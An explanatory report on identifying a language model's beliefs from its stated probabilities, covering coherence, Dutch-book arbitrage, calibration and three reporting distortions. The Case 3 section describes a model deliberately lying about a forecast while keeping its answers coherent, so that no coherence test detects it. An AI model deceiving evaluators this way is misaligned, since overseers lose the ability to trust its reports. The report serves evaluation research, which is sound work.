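# When a Model's Internal Beliefs Can Be Identified from Its Stated Probabilities

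## Beliefs, stated probabilities and what it means to identify one from the other

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, generate text by predicting what comes next. People now also ask them for probabilities, such as how likely a patient is to have a disease or a candidate is to win. The probability a model gives in its answer is its *stated probability*. That number may reflect what the model has learned about the world, but the same number could also result from a habitual way of answering, a tendency to agree with the user, or the wording of the question.

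Suppose an evaluator asks a model how likely it is that a certain bill will pass this year, and the model answers 60%. In a fresh session, the evaluator asks how likely it is that the bill will *not* pass this year, and the model again answers 60%. The two probabilities should sum to 100%, but they sum to 120%. Several explanations fit these answers. The model may believe the chance of passage is 50% and tend to add ten points to whatever outcome a question mentions. It may believe the chance is 60%, and the word "not" had no effect on the second answer. It might believe the chance is 40%, with the first answer inflated because the question sounded hopeful. Or perhaps nothing in the model counts as a belief, and "60%" is just what it tends to write when a question sounds uncertain.

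Such pairs of answers occur in practice. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) gave Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model, 160 items with three possible labels each. In one kind of item, the model judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For each label, they asked separately whether it was true that the label applied and whether it was true that it did not, which made 480 pairs. On average, the sum of the model's written probabilities for a statement and its negation differed from one by 0.12. In 57 pairs, both probabilities fell on the same side of 50%, so anyone acting on the likelier answer would have accepted both statements or rejected both.

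### Written probabilities and token probabilities

An evaluator can also get a probability from a language model without asking it to write one. Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step they compute a probability for every token that might come next. Multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens gives the probability of a whole phrase. An evaluator with access to these numbers can ask a yes-or-no question and read off the probability of "yes". *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) classes a probability printed as text as "a separate observable channel", and the two channels can disagree badly. Li and colleagues read the token probabilities for their 480 pairs, and in 196 of them "no" was more probable than "yes" for both the statement and its negation. The two probabilities of "yes" summed to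 about 0.74 on average, which indicates a lean toward "no", while the written probabilities summed to about 1.05, a slight lean toward "yes".

Token probabilities also reflect habits of expression. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2026) cites the finding that language models are biased towards describing bananas as green, presumably because people rarely bother to mention that a banana is yellow. A model with this bias has learned something true about how people write, but anyone who reads its token probabilities as estimates of what colour bananas are will be misled.

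Wagner and Abend's main example is a biased coin that lands heads 70% of the time. If a model is simply continuing a story about a toss, its probability for the token "heads" should match how often writers say "heads", which need not be 70%. If the model has to predict the toss and be right as often as possible, it should answer "heads" every time, so its token probability should be near 100%. The 70% figure appears reliably only if the question asks for the coin's probability and the model writes it out. Wagner and Abend conclude that written probabilities are the sound way to ask about events, though they grant that current models often write poor ones.

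The probability a model assigns to an answer's tokens also depends on the text before the answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, took answers that five open models had given to questions from four datasets and measured the average token probability of each fixed answer in different contexts. The mean was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after a prompt requesting a best guess and the probability that it was correct. Part of the rise may come from scoring an answer in the context where the model first produced it, since answers that came from another prompt scored 0.187 lower there. Even so, a number that changes this much while the question and the answer stay the same can hardly be the model's degree of belief in that answer.

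A model generates text by sampling tokens at random according to their probabilities, so a written "75%" is one of several numbers it might have written. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, consider asking the model many times and looking at the spread of its answers. That spread depends partly on settings the user chooses, such as the "temperature", which makes the token probabilities more or less even. Keeling and Street think an evaluator can avoid this problem by keeping the settings neutral, but they find no account of why the spread of answers should track a belief.

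### From a belief to a stated probability

It helps to separate two things that might lie behind a stated probability. A *belief*, in the sense used here, is a state of the model that stands for how likely something is and helps produce its answers and choices. A model's beliefs taken together, if they give a probability to every outcome under discussion, make up its *world model*. The *reporting process* is whatever turns a belief into a stated probability, including bias, deference to the user, effects of wording and plain noise. The picture is then:

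belief → reporting process → stated probability

Wagner and Abend make a similar distinction when they name two conditions that must hold for an agent's predictions to reveal the real probability of an event. The agent's estimate must be correct, and its predictions must report that estimate faithfully. An agent that always names the most likely outcome fails the second condition. Either condition can fail without the other. If an event has a real chance of 50% and a model states 60%, the model may be faithfully reporting a mistaken belief or distorting a correct one. The stated number is the same in both cases, but better information would help only in the first.

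For the bill, write *b* for the model's belief that it will pass, and write *d*₁ and *d*₂ for whatever the reporting process adds to the first answer and to the second. Then

0.60 = *b* + *d*₁

0.60 = (1 − *b*) + *d*₂

There are two equations here and three unknowns.

### Identifiable and partially identified

Statisticians call a quantity *identifiable* when the observable data, under stated assumptions, determine it uniquely. Suppose a café receipt shows only a total of $10 for a coffee and a sandwich. The price of the coffee is not identifiable from this receipt, or even from a thousand more receipts for the same order. It is *partially identified*, meaning that the data narrow it to a set of possible values. If nothing on the menu has a negative price, the coffee cost between $0 and $10. If we also know that sandwiches there cost at least $6, the coffee cost at most $4. A second receipt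 showing $13 for two coffees and a sandwich would identify the price of a coffee as $3, provided that prices stayed the same between the two visits.

The two answers about the bill work in much the same way. Adding the equations eliminates *b* and leaves *d*₁ + *d*₂ = 0.20. The answers therefore identify the total distortion, 20 points, but not the belief. A belief of 90%, for example, fits if the first answer was lowered by 30 points and the second raised by 50. To narrow down the belief, the evaluator has to assume something about the reporting process. If the process inflates both answers equally, the belief is 50%. If it only inflates, by an unknown amount in each case, the belief is between 40% and 60%. The answers give no reason to prefer one of these assumptions to the other. Repeating the two questions would average out some noise, but only a new kind of question, or outside knowledge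 of how the model reports, could supply the missing information, as the second receipt did.

The equations also assume that both answers depend on a single value of *b*. If the model's beliefs about the bill are inconsistent with each other, no such value exists.

### Coherence, calibration and accuracy

A set of probabilities is *coherent* if all of them could come from a single probability distribution. For example, the probabilities of an event and its negation must sum to one, and rain tomorrow morning cannot be more probable than rain tomorrow. The classic argument for coherence is Bruno de Finetti's theorem that anyone willing to bet at incoherent odds can be offered a set of bets that loses money whatever happens.

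Calibration and accuracy concern how well probabilities match the world, unlike coherence, which concerns how they fit each other. A forecaster is *calibrated* if about 80% of the events they give a probability of 80% happen, and likewise for other probabilities. *Accuracy* is how close the probabilities are to what happened, event by event. A common measure is the *Brier score*, the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. Lower is better, and answering 50% to everything scores 0.25.

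A forecaster can have any one of these without the other two. Suppose it rains on 50 out of 100 days, and each evening three forecasters each state the probability that it will rain the next day and the probability that it won't.

Ada answers 95% and 5% every evening. Her answers are coherent, but it rains on only half of those days, so she is badly calibrated, and her Brier score is 0.45.

Ben always answers 50% when asked whether it will rain. When asked whether it will be dry, he answers 70% on half of the evenings and 30% on the other half, and the next day is dry 70% and 30% of the time, respectively. He is therefore perfectly calibrated, but his two answers don't sum to 100% on any evening, and his score of 0.23 is hardly better than a coin-flipper's.

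Cleo forecasts the weather, giving 90% to whatever then happens and 20% to whatever does not. Her score is an excellent 0.025. But her probabilities for an event and its negation sum to 110%, so she is incoherent, and she is also miscalibrated because the events she puts at 90% always happen.

Coherence is useful for studying a model's beliefs because an evaluator can check it without waiting for outcomes or knowing the right answers. Ada's case shows what coherence leaves open. Calibration has a gap too, since a model could be calibrated by imitating a calibrated person, whatever its own state of information. Keeling and Street take this point from earlier work on training models to express uncertainty.

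### What would count as a belief

So far the word "belief" has stood for a state that may or may not exist. Economists and psychologists often use payments to elicit people's beliefs. An experimenter can promise someone who announces probability *x* for a claim $1 − (1 − *x*)² if the claim is true and $1 − *x*² if it is false. Someone who wants the most money on average then does best by announcing exactly what they believe. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) point out in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that this method fails for language models, which cannot receive the money and may not care about it. They propose instead to examine the patterns of numbers a model computes while processing a sentence, and they set four criteria for calling such a pattern belief-like, each of which can be met to a greater or lesser degree.

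Their first criterion, *accuracy*, requires the pattern to track truth on questions where the model ought to know the answer, because true beliefs should help explain why models perform so well. *Coherence* requires the pattern to follow the rules of logic and probability, and to stay stable when a sentence is reworded without changing its meaning. *Uniformity* requires the same pattern to mark truth across subjects, such as the locations of cities and the sizes of numbers. Herrmann and Levinstein defend it on practical grounds, since a pattern that changed with every topic would be of little help to anyone trying to read it. *Use* requires the model to draw on the pattern in producing its output. In one of their examples, a model recommends taking an umbrella into the rain. If researchers shift its internal marking of "umbrellas help keep people dry" from true toward false, and the model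 then recommends a newspaper instead, the change is evidence that the model uses the pattern.

They think accuracy and coherence are too weak on their own. In any test set of settled facts, the true statements are also easy to verify online, so accuracy can't show whether a pattern tracks truth or only truth that is easy to verify. A pattern that tracked what most Westerners believe could also pass a coherence test. The argument seems right, and it applies to the puzzle of the bill. Even if the model had answered 60% and 40%, that would have been evidence about only one of the four criteria, and about its stated answers rather than its internal workings.

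*Interpretationism*, a rival view that philosophers associate with Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, holds that a system has beliefs and desires if its behaviour is well explained by supposing that it has them and is rational. The system doesn't need any particular inner pattern. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) applies this idea to cases in which a model makes up a new name and uses it to refer to something. Interpretationists can count such cases as direct evidence of beliefs, because they are easier to explain by attributing beliefs and intentions to the model than by the details of its implementation. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) base an experiment on this view, testing whether one inferred number predicts a model's answers to many different prompts. Other theories also allow for machine belief, and *AI Wellbeing*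 (2025) finds that almost all the theories of belief it considers suggest that language agents can have beliefs.

The interpretationist definition depends on the word "rational". In an essay on the psychology of language models, Wilder notes that any behaviour makes sense if one may attribute sufficiently bizarre beliefs, so the attribution is empty without some standard for what a rational agent would believe and do. He also asks who the believer is, which could be the underlying model, the model together with its instructions, or the model in the middle of a particular conversation. The evaluator who asked about the bill used two separate sessions, so if beliefs belong to conversations, the two answers of 60% may come from two believers who disagree.

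Some philosophers doubt that language models have *credences*, or degrees of belief. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, give two reasons for this doubt and try to answer both. The first is that a belief, unlike an act of imagining, is defective if it is false. The internal states of a model trained only to predict text are defective when they predict text badly, so a false representation that helps with prediction is not defective. They answer that further training that rewards truthful responses can make truth the standard for those states, so a chatbot may have beliefs although the raw text predictor does not.

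The other reason is that a model's probabilities attach to tokens, while a credence attaches to a proposition. To get a credence from token probabilities, Hofweber and colleagues consider the question "Is it the case that *p*?" and add up the probabilities of all the ways of assenting. They divide this sum by the combined probability of assenting and dissenting, and take the result to be the model's credence in *p*. Keeling and Street reject nearly the same formula because it ignores replies such as "probably" and "perhaps", which also express an attitude to *p*, and because models give different token probabilities when the same question is worded differently. Hofweber and colleagues deliberately leave out hedged replies, which they treat as the model's comments on its own state of knowledge. This fairly answers the first objection but not the second, because the formula still relies on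 one wording of the question.

On this account, a model that learned from sufficiently incoherent text can have credences above 50% in both *p* and its negation, because the requirement that the two sum to one is a norm for rational believers and not part of what a credence is. A model could then have a credence of 60% that the bill will pass and 60% that it won't, and report both accurately. An interpretationist would more naturally attribute a single credence somewhere in the middle and treat the reports as inaccurate, since attributing beliefs presupposes a fair degree of rationality. Keeling and Street find it plausible that models have credences but stay agnostic because they judge the evidence inconclusive, and they warn that the usual ways of measuring credences could fail even if models have them. Hofweber and colleagues limit their proposal to the beliefs that a model's answers reveal,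 and say it would not work for a model able to answer contrary to what it believes.

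## Which distortions coherence can expose and which it cannot

If a model's beliefs are coherent, any incoherence in its stated probabilities must come from the reporting process. An evaluator may be able to use that incoherence to identify the distortion and then recover the beliefs. Some kinds of distortion leave enough evidence in the answers for the evaluator to undo them completely, but others produce answers as coherent as an honest report.

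### De Finetti's theorem

The stake of a bet on an event is the amount it pays out if the event happens. To someone who gives the event a probability of 60%, $0.60 is a fair price for a bet with a stake of $1, and they should be as willing to sell the bet at that price as to buy it. Now let a bettor buy and sell bets at the prices that someone's stated probabilities imply. A set of such bets that makes the bettor a profit whatever happens is a *Dutch book*. De Finetti's theorem applies to any finite list of events whose logical relations we know:

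The stated probabilities are coherent if and only if there is no Dutch book against them.

The answers about the bill illustrate one direction. The model put 60% on passage and 60% on failure, so the bettor sells it a $1 bet on each and collects $1.20. Exactly one bet pays out, so the bettor gains $0.20 either way. The other direction is that nobody can make a Dutch book against coherent probabilities. If the probabilities all come from one distribution, each bet at those prices has an average profit of zero under that distribution, and so does any combination of the bets. A combination that won in every outcome would have a positive average profit, so there can't be one. The theorem goes back to de Finetti's *La prévision* (1937), although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* credits the second direction to independent proofs by Lehman and Kemeny in 1955.

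De Finetti identified a person's degrees of belief with the odds at which they would bet. On that definition, no reporting process separates the two, so a test of the odds is a test of the beliefs. But the proof uses only the odds, which can differ from the beliefs even when the person is being sensible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who must post odds on a sentence that is either a logical truth or a logical falsehood, without knowing which. Any price between $0 and $1 exposes them to a certain loss, because only one result is possible. They may do better to post $0 or $1 and hope to be right, even though their actual confidence is 50%.

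*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) works out the bets a trader could place against language models' forecasts. It treats coherence as a property of a model's responses, which may or may not correspond to its beliefs.

### The size of a Dutch book

De Finetti's theorem only separates coherent answers from incoherent ones, so a pair that sums to 101% fails just as a pair that sums to 180% does. To measure the degree of incoherence, Andrews and Sarkar compute the *arbitrage profit*, the largest profit that a bettor can guarantee per unit staked. Work in formal epistemology had already used Dutch books to measure how incoherent a person is, as De Bona and Finger (2014) mention in *Notes on measuring inconsistency in probabilistic logic*.

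Write *p*₁, …, *p*ₙ for the stated probabilities of *n* events, and *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ for the bettor's stakes on them, with a negative stake for a bet against an event. List the possible outcomes in enough detail that each one settles every event, and let *M*ᵢⱼ be 1 if event *i* happens in outcome *j* and 0 if it doesn't. In outcome *j* the bettor's profit is

*x*₁(*M*₁ⱼ − *p*₁) + … + *x*ₙ(*M*ₙⱼ − *p*ₙ)

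The bettor chooses the stakes to maximise this profit in the worst outcome, while keeping |*x*₁| + … + |*x*ₙ| to at most 1. The limit is needed because doubling every stake would double the profit. This is a *linear program*, a standard type of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. For the bill, the best choice is to bet half a unit against each of the two events. The bettor collects 2 × 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.60 and pays out 0.50, so the arbitrage profit is 0.10.

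Andrews and Sarkar prove that this profit equals the distance from the stated probabilities to the nearest coherent set of probabilities for the same events. The distance to a coherent set is the largest gap between any of its probabilities and the corresponding stated one. For the bill, the nearest coherent set is 50% and 50%, which differs from each stated probability by 0.10.

Averaging the bettor's profit proves half of the result. For any coherent set *q*₁, …, *q*ₙ and any stakes *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ within the limit, the bettor's average profit under the distribution behind the *q*s is *x*₁(*q*₁ − *p*₁) + … + *x*ₙ(*q*ₙ − *p*ₙ), which can't be more than the largest gap between the *q*s and the *p*s. The profit in the worst outcome can't be more than the average, so no bettor can guarantee more than the largest gap to any coherent set, including the nearest. The minimax theorem of game theory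 implies that some choice of stakes guarantees exactly the largest gap to the nearest coherent set.

The nearest coherent set isn't necessarily what the model believes. The result is only about distances between lists of numbers, and a reporting process can leave the model's answers further from its belief than from the nearest coherent set. The two answers of 60% would also fit a belief of 90%, for example. The nearest set also depends on how we measure distance. If we add up the gaps instead of taking the largest, every coherent pair from 40% and 60% to 60% and 40% is equally close to the model's answers.

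Kato (2026), in *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence*, proves a related limit for calibration. When a model gives incoherent answers to a group of related questions, an evaluator can establish a minimum amount of miscalibration for the whole group before knowing the outcomes. But the evaluator can't attribute any of it to a particular question without assuming something about the others.

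The size of the profit depends on the betting rules too. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) considers a forecaster whose current probabilities differ from those it expects to have, on average, after learning more. Let *D* be the largest difference between these two probabilities for any event. Under a limit on the parties' liability, the largest sure loss is *D*/(1 + *D*) of initial wealth, or about 9% when *D* is 0.10. Under Andrews and Sarkar's limit on total stakes, adding events to the list can raise the profit but never lower it. Two models' figures are comparable only if the bets and the events are the same.

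### Three distortions of the same beliefs

A different bill may pass this year, pass later or never pass. A model's beliefs in these outcomes are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, respectively. The table shows its beliefs about the outcomes and their combinations, and the answers that three reporting processes would produce. The derivations and numbers for the three cases are original to this report unless the text names a source.

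| Event | Belief | Straight line | Increasing curve | Reweighted outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| This year | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.429 |
| Later | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.214 |
| Never | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.357 |
| This year or later | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.643 |
| This year or never | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.786 |
| Later or never | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.571 |

### Case 1: one straight line for every event

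In the first case, the reporting process applies the same formula to every belief:

report = *a* + *b* × belief

Here *a* and *b* are fixed numbers, although *b* stood for a belief in the equations for the first bill. In the table *a* is 0.1 and *b* is 0.8, which pulls every probability toward 50%. Some psychological models of judgment predict a distortion of this form.

The beliefs in an event and its negation sum to 1, so the reports sum to 2*a* + *b*. For a set of three outcomes, exactly one of which must happen, the reports sum to 3*a* + *b*. Call these two sums *S*₂ and *S*₃. Then

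*a* = *S*₃ − *S*₂

*b* = *S*₂ − 2*a* = 3*S*₂ − 2*S*₃

In the table, the reports for each event and its negation sum to 1, as 0.26 and 0.74 do, so an evaluator who checked only negations would find nothing wrong. But the reports for the three single outcomes sum to 1.10. If the reports are a straight-line function of the beliefs, then *a* = 1.10 − 1 = 0.10 and *b* = 3 − 2.20 = 0.80. Subtracting 0.10 from each of the three reports and dividing by 0.80 recovers the beliefs 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, so they are identifiable.

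The nearest coherent set would have been a poor guide to the model's beliefs here. The arbitrage profit is a third of the excess 0.10, or about 0.033, and the nearest set lowers each of the three reports by that amount, to 0.227, 0.307 and 0.467. The model had reported its actual belief of 0.50 for "never", so the correction makes that report inaccurate.

All of this depends on the straight line being correct, which the evaluator can partly test. With four outcomes, the stated probabilities should sum to 4*a* + *b*, or 1.20 in the example, and any other total would show that the line is wrong. The line also implies that the model gives 10% to events it considers impossible and 90% to events it considers certain. A model that correctly gives 0% to an outright contradiction doesn't fit the line at that end of the scale.

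If the line does hold, coherence can reveal how the reports distort the model's beliefs. When *S*₂ and *S*₃ both equal 1, the formulas give *a* = 0 and *b* = 1, so the model is reporting exactly what it believes. At the other extreme, a model that answers 50% to every question has sums of 1 and 1.5, which give *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0. Its beliefs don't affect its answers, so they can't be recovered from them. Small errors in the reports matter less. If the report for "never" were 0.52 instead of 0.50, the recovered beliefs would be about 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53.

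### Case 2: an unknown increasing distortion

An evaluator can rarely justify assuming that the distortion is a straight line. A weaker assumption is that the same increasing distortion applies to all events, so the model reports higher numbers for events it thinks are more likely. The reports in the fourth column of the table satisfy this assumption because they rise from 0.24 to 0.76 in the same order as the beliefs, although a belief of 0.2 becomes 0.24 and a belief of 0.3 becomes 0.26.

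These reports are also coherent. The probabilities reported for the three single outcomes sum to 1, and the probability reported for each combination is the sum of those reported for the outcomes in it. No Dutch book exists against these reports, and an evaluator with only these answers would have no sign that anything was wrong.

The evaluator can still use the order of the reports to narrow down the beliefs. "Never" and "this year or later" both have a report of 0.50. Under an increasing distortion, equal reports mean equal beliefs, and since one event is the negation of the other, both beliefs must be 0.5. (For the same reason, two answers of 60% about the first bill would imply a belief of 50%.) The beliefs in "this year" and "later" therefore add up to 0.5, and since "this year" has the lower report, the belief in it is between 0 and 0.25. Every split in that range puts all the events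 in the same order, so the beliefs are only partially identified, and further analysis of the same answers can't narrow the range.

This is an instance of the old problem of recovering probabilities from judgments of which event is more likely. *Comment on Peter C. Fishburn, The Axioms of Subjective Probability* notes that when a finite set of such judgments fits more than one distribution, conditional probabilities are not unique either. The probability that the bill passes this year, given that it passes at all, could be anything between 0 and 50%. The model's reports imply 48%, while its beliefs imply 40%.

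Some answers would rule out Case 2. If the model rated "this year" above "later" but "this year or never" below "later or never", no increasing distortion of coherent beliefs could produce those ratings, because adding the same separate outcome to both sides can't reverse their order. Checks of this kind don't always detect incoherence. *A foundation for probabilistic beliefs with or without atoms* (Mackenzie, 2019) cites a 1959 result by Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg that some orderings of finitely many events obey all the basic rules of comparison even though no probability distribution agrees with them.

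### A fair wheel as a reference

The evaluator can learn more about the model's beliefs by also asking about events whose probabilities the model knows. Suppose the model answers questions about a fair wheel with ten equal sectors, and the same distortion applies to those answers. Its belief that the wheel will stop in one of two named sectors is 0.2, and it reports 0.24. It also reports 0.24 for "this year", so its belief in "this year" must be 0.2. Similarly, its report for three sectors matches its report for "later", so its belief in "later" must be 0.3.

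The evaluator can bound a belief without an exact match. If the report for an event falls between the reports for *k* and *k* + 1 sectors out of *n*, the belief lies between *k*/*n* and (*k* + 1)/*n*. With 100 sectors, this range is one percentage point wide. The evaluator can also check whether the model considers the wheel fair. If the model's reports for the single sectors are all equal, so are its beliefs about them, and since those *n* beliefs sum to 1, each must be 1/*n*.

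The wheel also exposes the distortion. The model reports 0.24 for each of the five pairs that make up the wheel's ten sectors, so the reports sum to 1.20 instead of 1. An increasing distortion can therefore leave the reports on all the events of a small topic coherent but make the reports on a larger set incoherent. To be coherent on a wheel with *n* sectors, the model has to report *k*/*n* for every set of *k* sectors. If it does, its report on any topic differs from the belief behind it by at most 1/*n*.

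The reasoning resembles an argument that economists and statisticians have used to show when a person's probabilities are unique. According to Mackenzie, the founders of the subject assumed that the possibilities could be divided into arbitrarily many equally likely events. For any event, one can then count how many of *n* equally likely parts it outweighs, and as *n* grows, that count divided by *n* approaches a single number. Leonard Savage's 1954 theory used a stronger assumption, which ensures that the resulting probabilities put all events in the right order. Savage derived the comparisons of which events are more likely from a person's choices among acts with uncertain results, so the argument can also work without stated probabilities. Weaker assumptions can be enough for uniqueness, and *Necessary and sufficient conditions for existence of a unique measure* discusses one due to Luce.

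The weak point is the assumption that the distortion affects answers about the wheel and the bill in the same way. A model can use simple division to answer 0.20 for two sectors out of ten, yet still report a belief of 0.2 about the bill as 0.24. Its answers about the wheel would then be perfect and its answers about the bill would stay coherent, so an evaluator who matched the two would wrongly infer a belief of 0.24 and see no sign of the error.

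Mackenzie notes that in Daniel Ellsberg's experiments, published in 1961, people systematically favoured events with known chances over events without them. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) cites evidence that language models show the same aversion to unknown risks. These findings are about choices, and stated probabilities may behave differently, but they are still a reason to doubt that a model uses the same process for a wheel and a bill. A better reference might be a set of events that seem as uncertain as the bill but whose probabilities the evaluator knows the model has learned, though such events are much harder to find than a wheel.

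### Case 3: reweighting whole outcomes

In the last column of the table, the reporting process reweights the outcomes instead of changing each answer separately. It triples the weight of "this year", which changes 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.5, then divides by their sum, 1.4, to get 0.429, 0.214 and 0.357. It answers every other question by adding the new probabilities of the relevant outcomes. The result is an ordinary probability distribution, so the arbitrage profit is zero for any list of events about the bill, however long.

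No coherence test can detect this distortion, and the answers don't narrow down the belief at all. Any belief that gives some probability to each outcome, such as 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, fits the answers with some choice of weights. Each weight is the outcome's reported probability divided by its believed probability.

Questions about conditional probabilities don't help either. Suppose the model learns that the bill will pass at some point. If it updates its beliefs first, they become 0.4 and 0.6, and tripling the weight of the first gives 0.667 and 0.333. If it reweights first and then updates, the first probability is 0.429/0.643, which is also 0.667. Chambers, Masatlioglu and Raymond (2023) study distortions for which the order makes no difference in *Coherent Distorted Beliefs*. They call these distortions coherent, a narrower use of the word than the one here.

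Chambers and colleagues prove that with three or more outcomes, and under mild conditions, the order makes no difference exactly when each distorted probability is proportional to

weight of the outcome × (original probability)^α

where the power α is a positive number that is the same for all outcomes. With equal weights and α = 2, the beliefs about the bill become 0.105, 0.237 and 0.658. A model that exaggerates its confidence in this way is also coherent. An evaluator has a better chance of catching it, however, by giving it evidence of known strength. Evidence that is twice as likely if the bill passes this year as it is otherwise should double the odds of "this year", but with α = 2 the reported odds quadruple. With α = 1, as in the table, they double as they should.

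The reweighted reports look normal because an honest model could have given the same ones. Such a model could have started with beliefs of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, then seen private evidence that was three times as likely if the bill passes this year as in either other case. Its beliefs would now be 0.429, 0.214 and 0.357. Chambers and colleagues describe pure reweighting this way, as if the person had received a private signal and updated on it correctly. An evaluator who doesn't know what a model has learned can't tell whether its reports reflect private evidence or distortion.

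Role-play, wishful thinking and deliberate deception can all have this form. A model playing an optimistic campaigner may give extra weight to the outcomes a campaigner would hope for, and its answers will fit together if it stays in character. Chambers and colleagues connect the pure reweighting formula to economic models of wishful thinking, in which people shift their beliefs toward outcomes they would enjoy, with a penalty that grows as they move away from the original belief. The formula also applies to a model that deliberately makes a bill look likelier to pass than it believes, as long as it works out all its answers from the altered distribution.

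To stay coherent, a model that lies about one outcome has to adjust its answers to every related question. If it raised its answer about "this year" to 0.429 but answered honestly about the other two outcomes, its probabilities would sum to 1.229 instead of 1. Coherence tests therefore make lying harder, but an able model may find these adjustments easy, especially if it settles on one false distribution and takes all its answers from it.

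A fair wheel doesn't help here, because the model can answer accurately about the wheel and still triple the weight of "this year". Matching the wheel to the bill would then suggest a belief of 0.429. It would help more to know one of the model's earlier beliefs about the bill. Chambers and colleagues show that the weights can be worked out from a belief known to be uniform. If the model once considered the three outcomes equally likely and reported 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the weights must be in the ratio 3 to 1 to 1. If the weights haven't changed since and α is 1, dividing the later reports by them and rescaling gives beliefs of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. But this requires the evaluator to know one of the model's beliefs in advance, and the model's beliefs are what the evaluator is trying to find out. If the weights changed with the person asking, comparing reports across contexts could reveal a shift,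 but not which context came closest to the belief.

### What passing every check establishes

Andrews treats de Finetti's theorem as an example of a *representation theorem*, a theorem that behaviour obeys certain rules if and only if some set of beliefs, goals or both would make sense of it. The other examples in *Revealed Rationality* concern purchases within a budget and investments with uncertain returns.

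If beliefs or goals of this kind make sense of behaviour, the behaviour must obey the rules, which justifies testing for violations. Andrews emphasises the converse, that whenever behaviour obeys the rules, such beliefs or goals exist. This means that the tests can be complete, leaving no incoherence in the answers undetected. An evaluator who checks only negations and a few other selected relations may miss violations, but the linear program will find any that exist, because an arbitrage profit of zero guarantees that some probability distribution fits all the answers.

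The guarantee covers only the answers the evaluator has already collected. In Case 2, the six reports about the bill passed every possible check, and the violation appeared only when the wheel added new reports. The choice of questions therefore matters as much as the analysis, and Andrews suggests having a second model look for questions that might reveal a violation in the first model's answers. In Case 3, no further question about the bill would uncover a violation.

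The theorem guarantees that a suitable distribution exists, but it doesn't identify which one the model believes. Andrews says explicitly that coherence doesn't restrict which beliefs or goals account for the behaviour, and that a perfectly coherent model could have terrible ones. Kato similarly argues about calibration that an error in a coherent belief, however large, can't be detected from the answers or their logical structure, so finding no incoherence means only that the belief is "not refuted".

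Andrews also recommends giving the model a fixed role for each batch of questions, such as weather forecaster, and testing for coherence only within that role, because it isn't clear that answers given in different roles ought to agree. This restriction is fair, but it limits what the test can show. The same model could be perfectly coherent as a campaigner and as a forecaster while giving the bill very different chances in each role, and we would have no more reason to take one set of answers as its beliefs than the other.

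### The same problem with preferences

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, found a similar difficulty in inferring people's preferences from their behaviour. They model a person as a *reward function*, which gives the value the person places on each action in each situation, and a *planner*, which turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and biases. In this analogy, the reward function corresponds to a model's beliefs, the planner to its reporting process, and the behaviour to its stated probabilities.

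Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable planner. Their proof, which they call trivial, uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the observed behaviour. The result holds even if the observer knows what the person would do in every situation, so more observation doesn't help. The same argument applies to stated probabilities. For any belief and any set of answers, there is a reporting process that ignores the belief and produces those answers.

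Armstrong and Mindermann argue that simplicity doesn't settle the matter, even though a planner that ignores its own goals looks contrived. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, and they find absurd explanations among the simplest. In one, the person is perfectly rational and values exactly whatever they do, and in another, the person has no preferences at all. A realistic account of human goals and biases takes a longer program than either. Every such account also has a counterpart of about the same length, in which the person has the opposite goals but pursues them badly in a way that produces the same behavior. These results are less rigorous than the first one, because the length of a program depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann concede that one could invent a language in which the results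 fail.

The simplest explanation of coherent stated probabilities is that the model believes them, and this is often a sensible starting assumption. In Case 3, however, an evaluator who relied on it would accept 0.429, 0.214 and 0.357 as the model's beliefs whether the model was honest, in character or lying.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs "normative assumptions" about the person's goals or planner, which observation alone can't supply. They note that people regularly judge one another to be irrational and often agree, so they must already share some of these assumptions. The straight line in Case 1 and the equal treatment of wheel and bill in Case 2 are assumptions that play the same role in identifying beliefs. A model's answers can contradict either assumption but can't prove it.

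## Consistency checks on forecasts of public events

Evaluators can't score a forecast until the outcome is known, but they can immediately check whether it is consistent with the model's other forecasts. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) proposed this approach in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* for cases where the correct answer can't be determined. For example, if a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 World Cup, it should give Argentina at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. If it gives a lower chance, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, although the evaluator can't tell which.

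Fluri and colleagues were mainly thinking of models that outperform people, as chess engines already do, and whose answers people therefore can't mark. Leela Chess Zero, one of the strongest engines, was consistent on most positions. But in rare cases its estimate of a player's winning chances changed by up to 69% when the researchers rotated or mirrored the board, which makes no difference to the game. So an engine can play excellently on average and still be severely inconsistent on particular positions.

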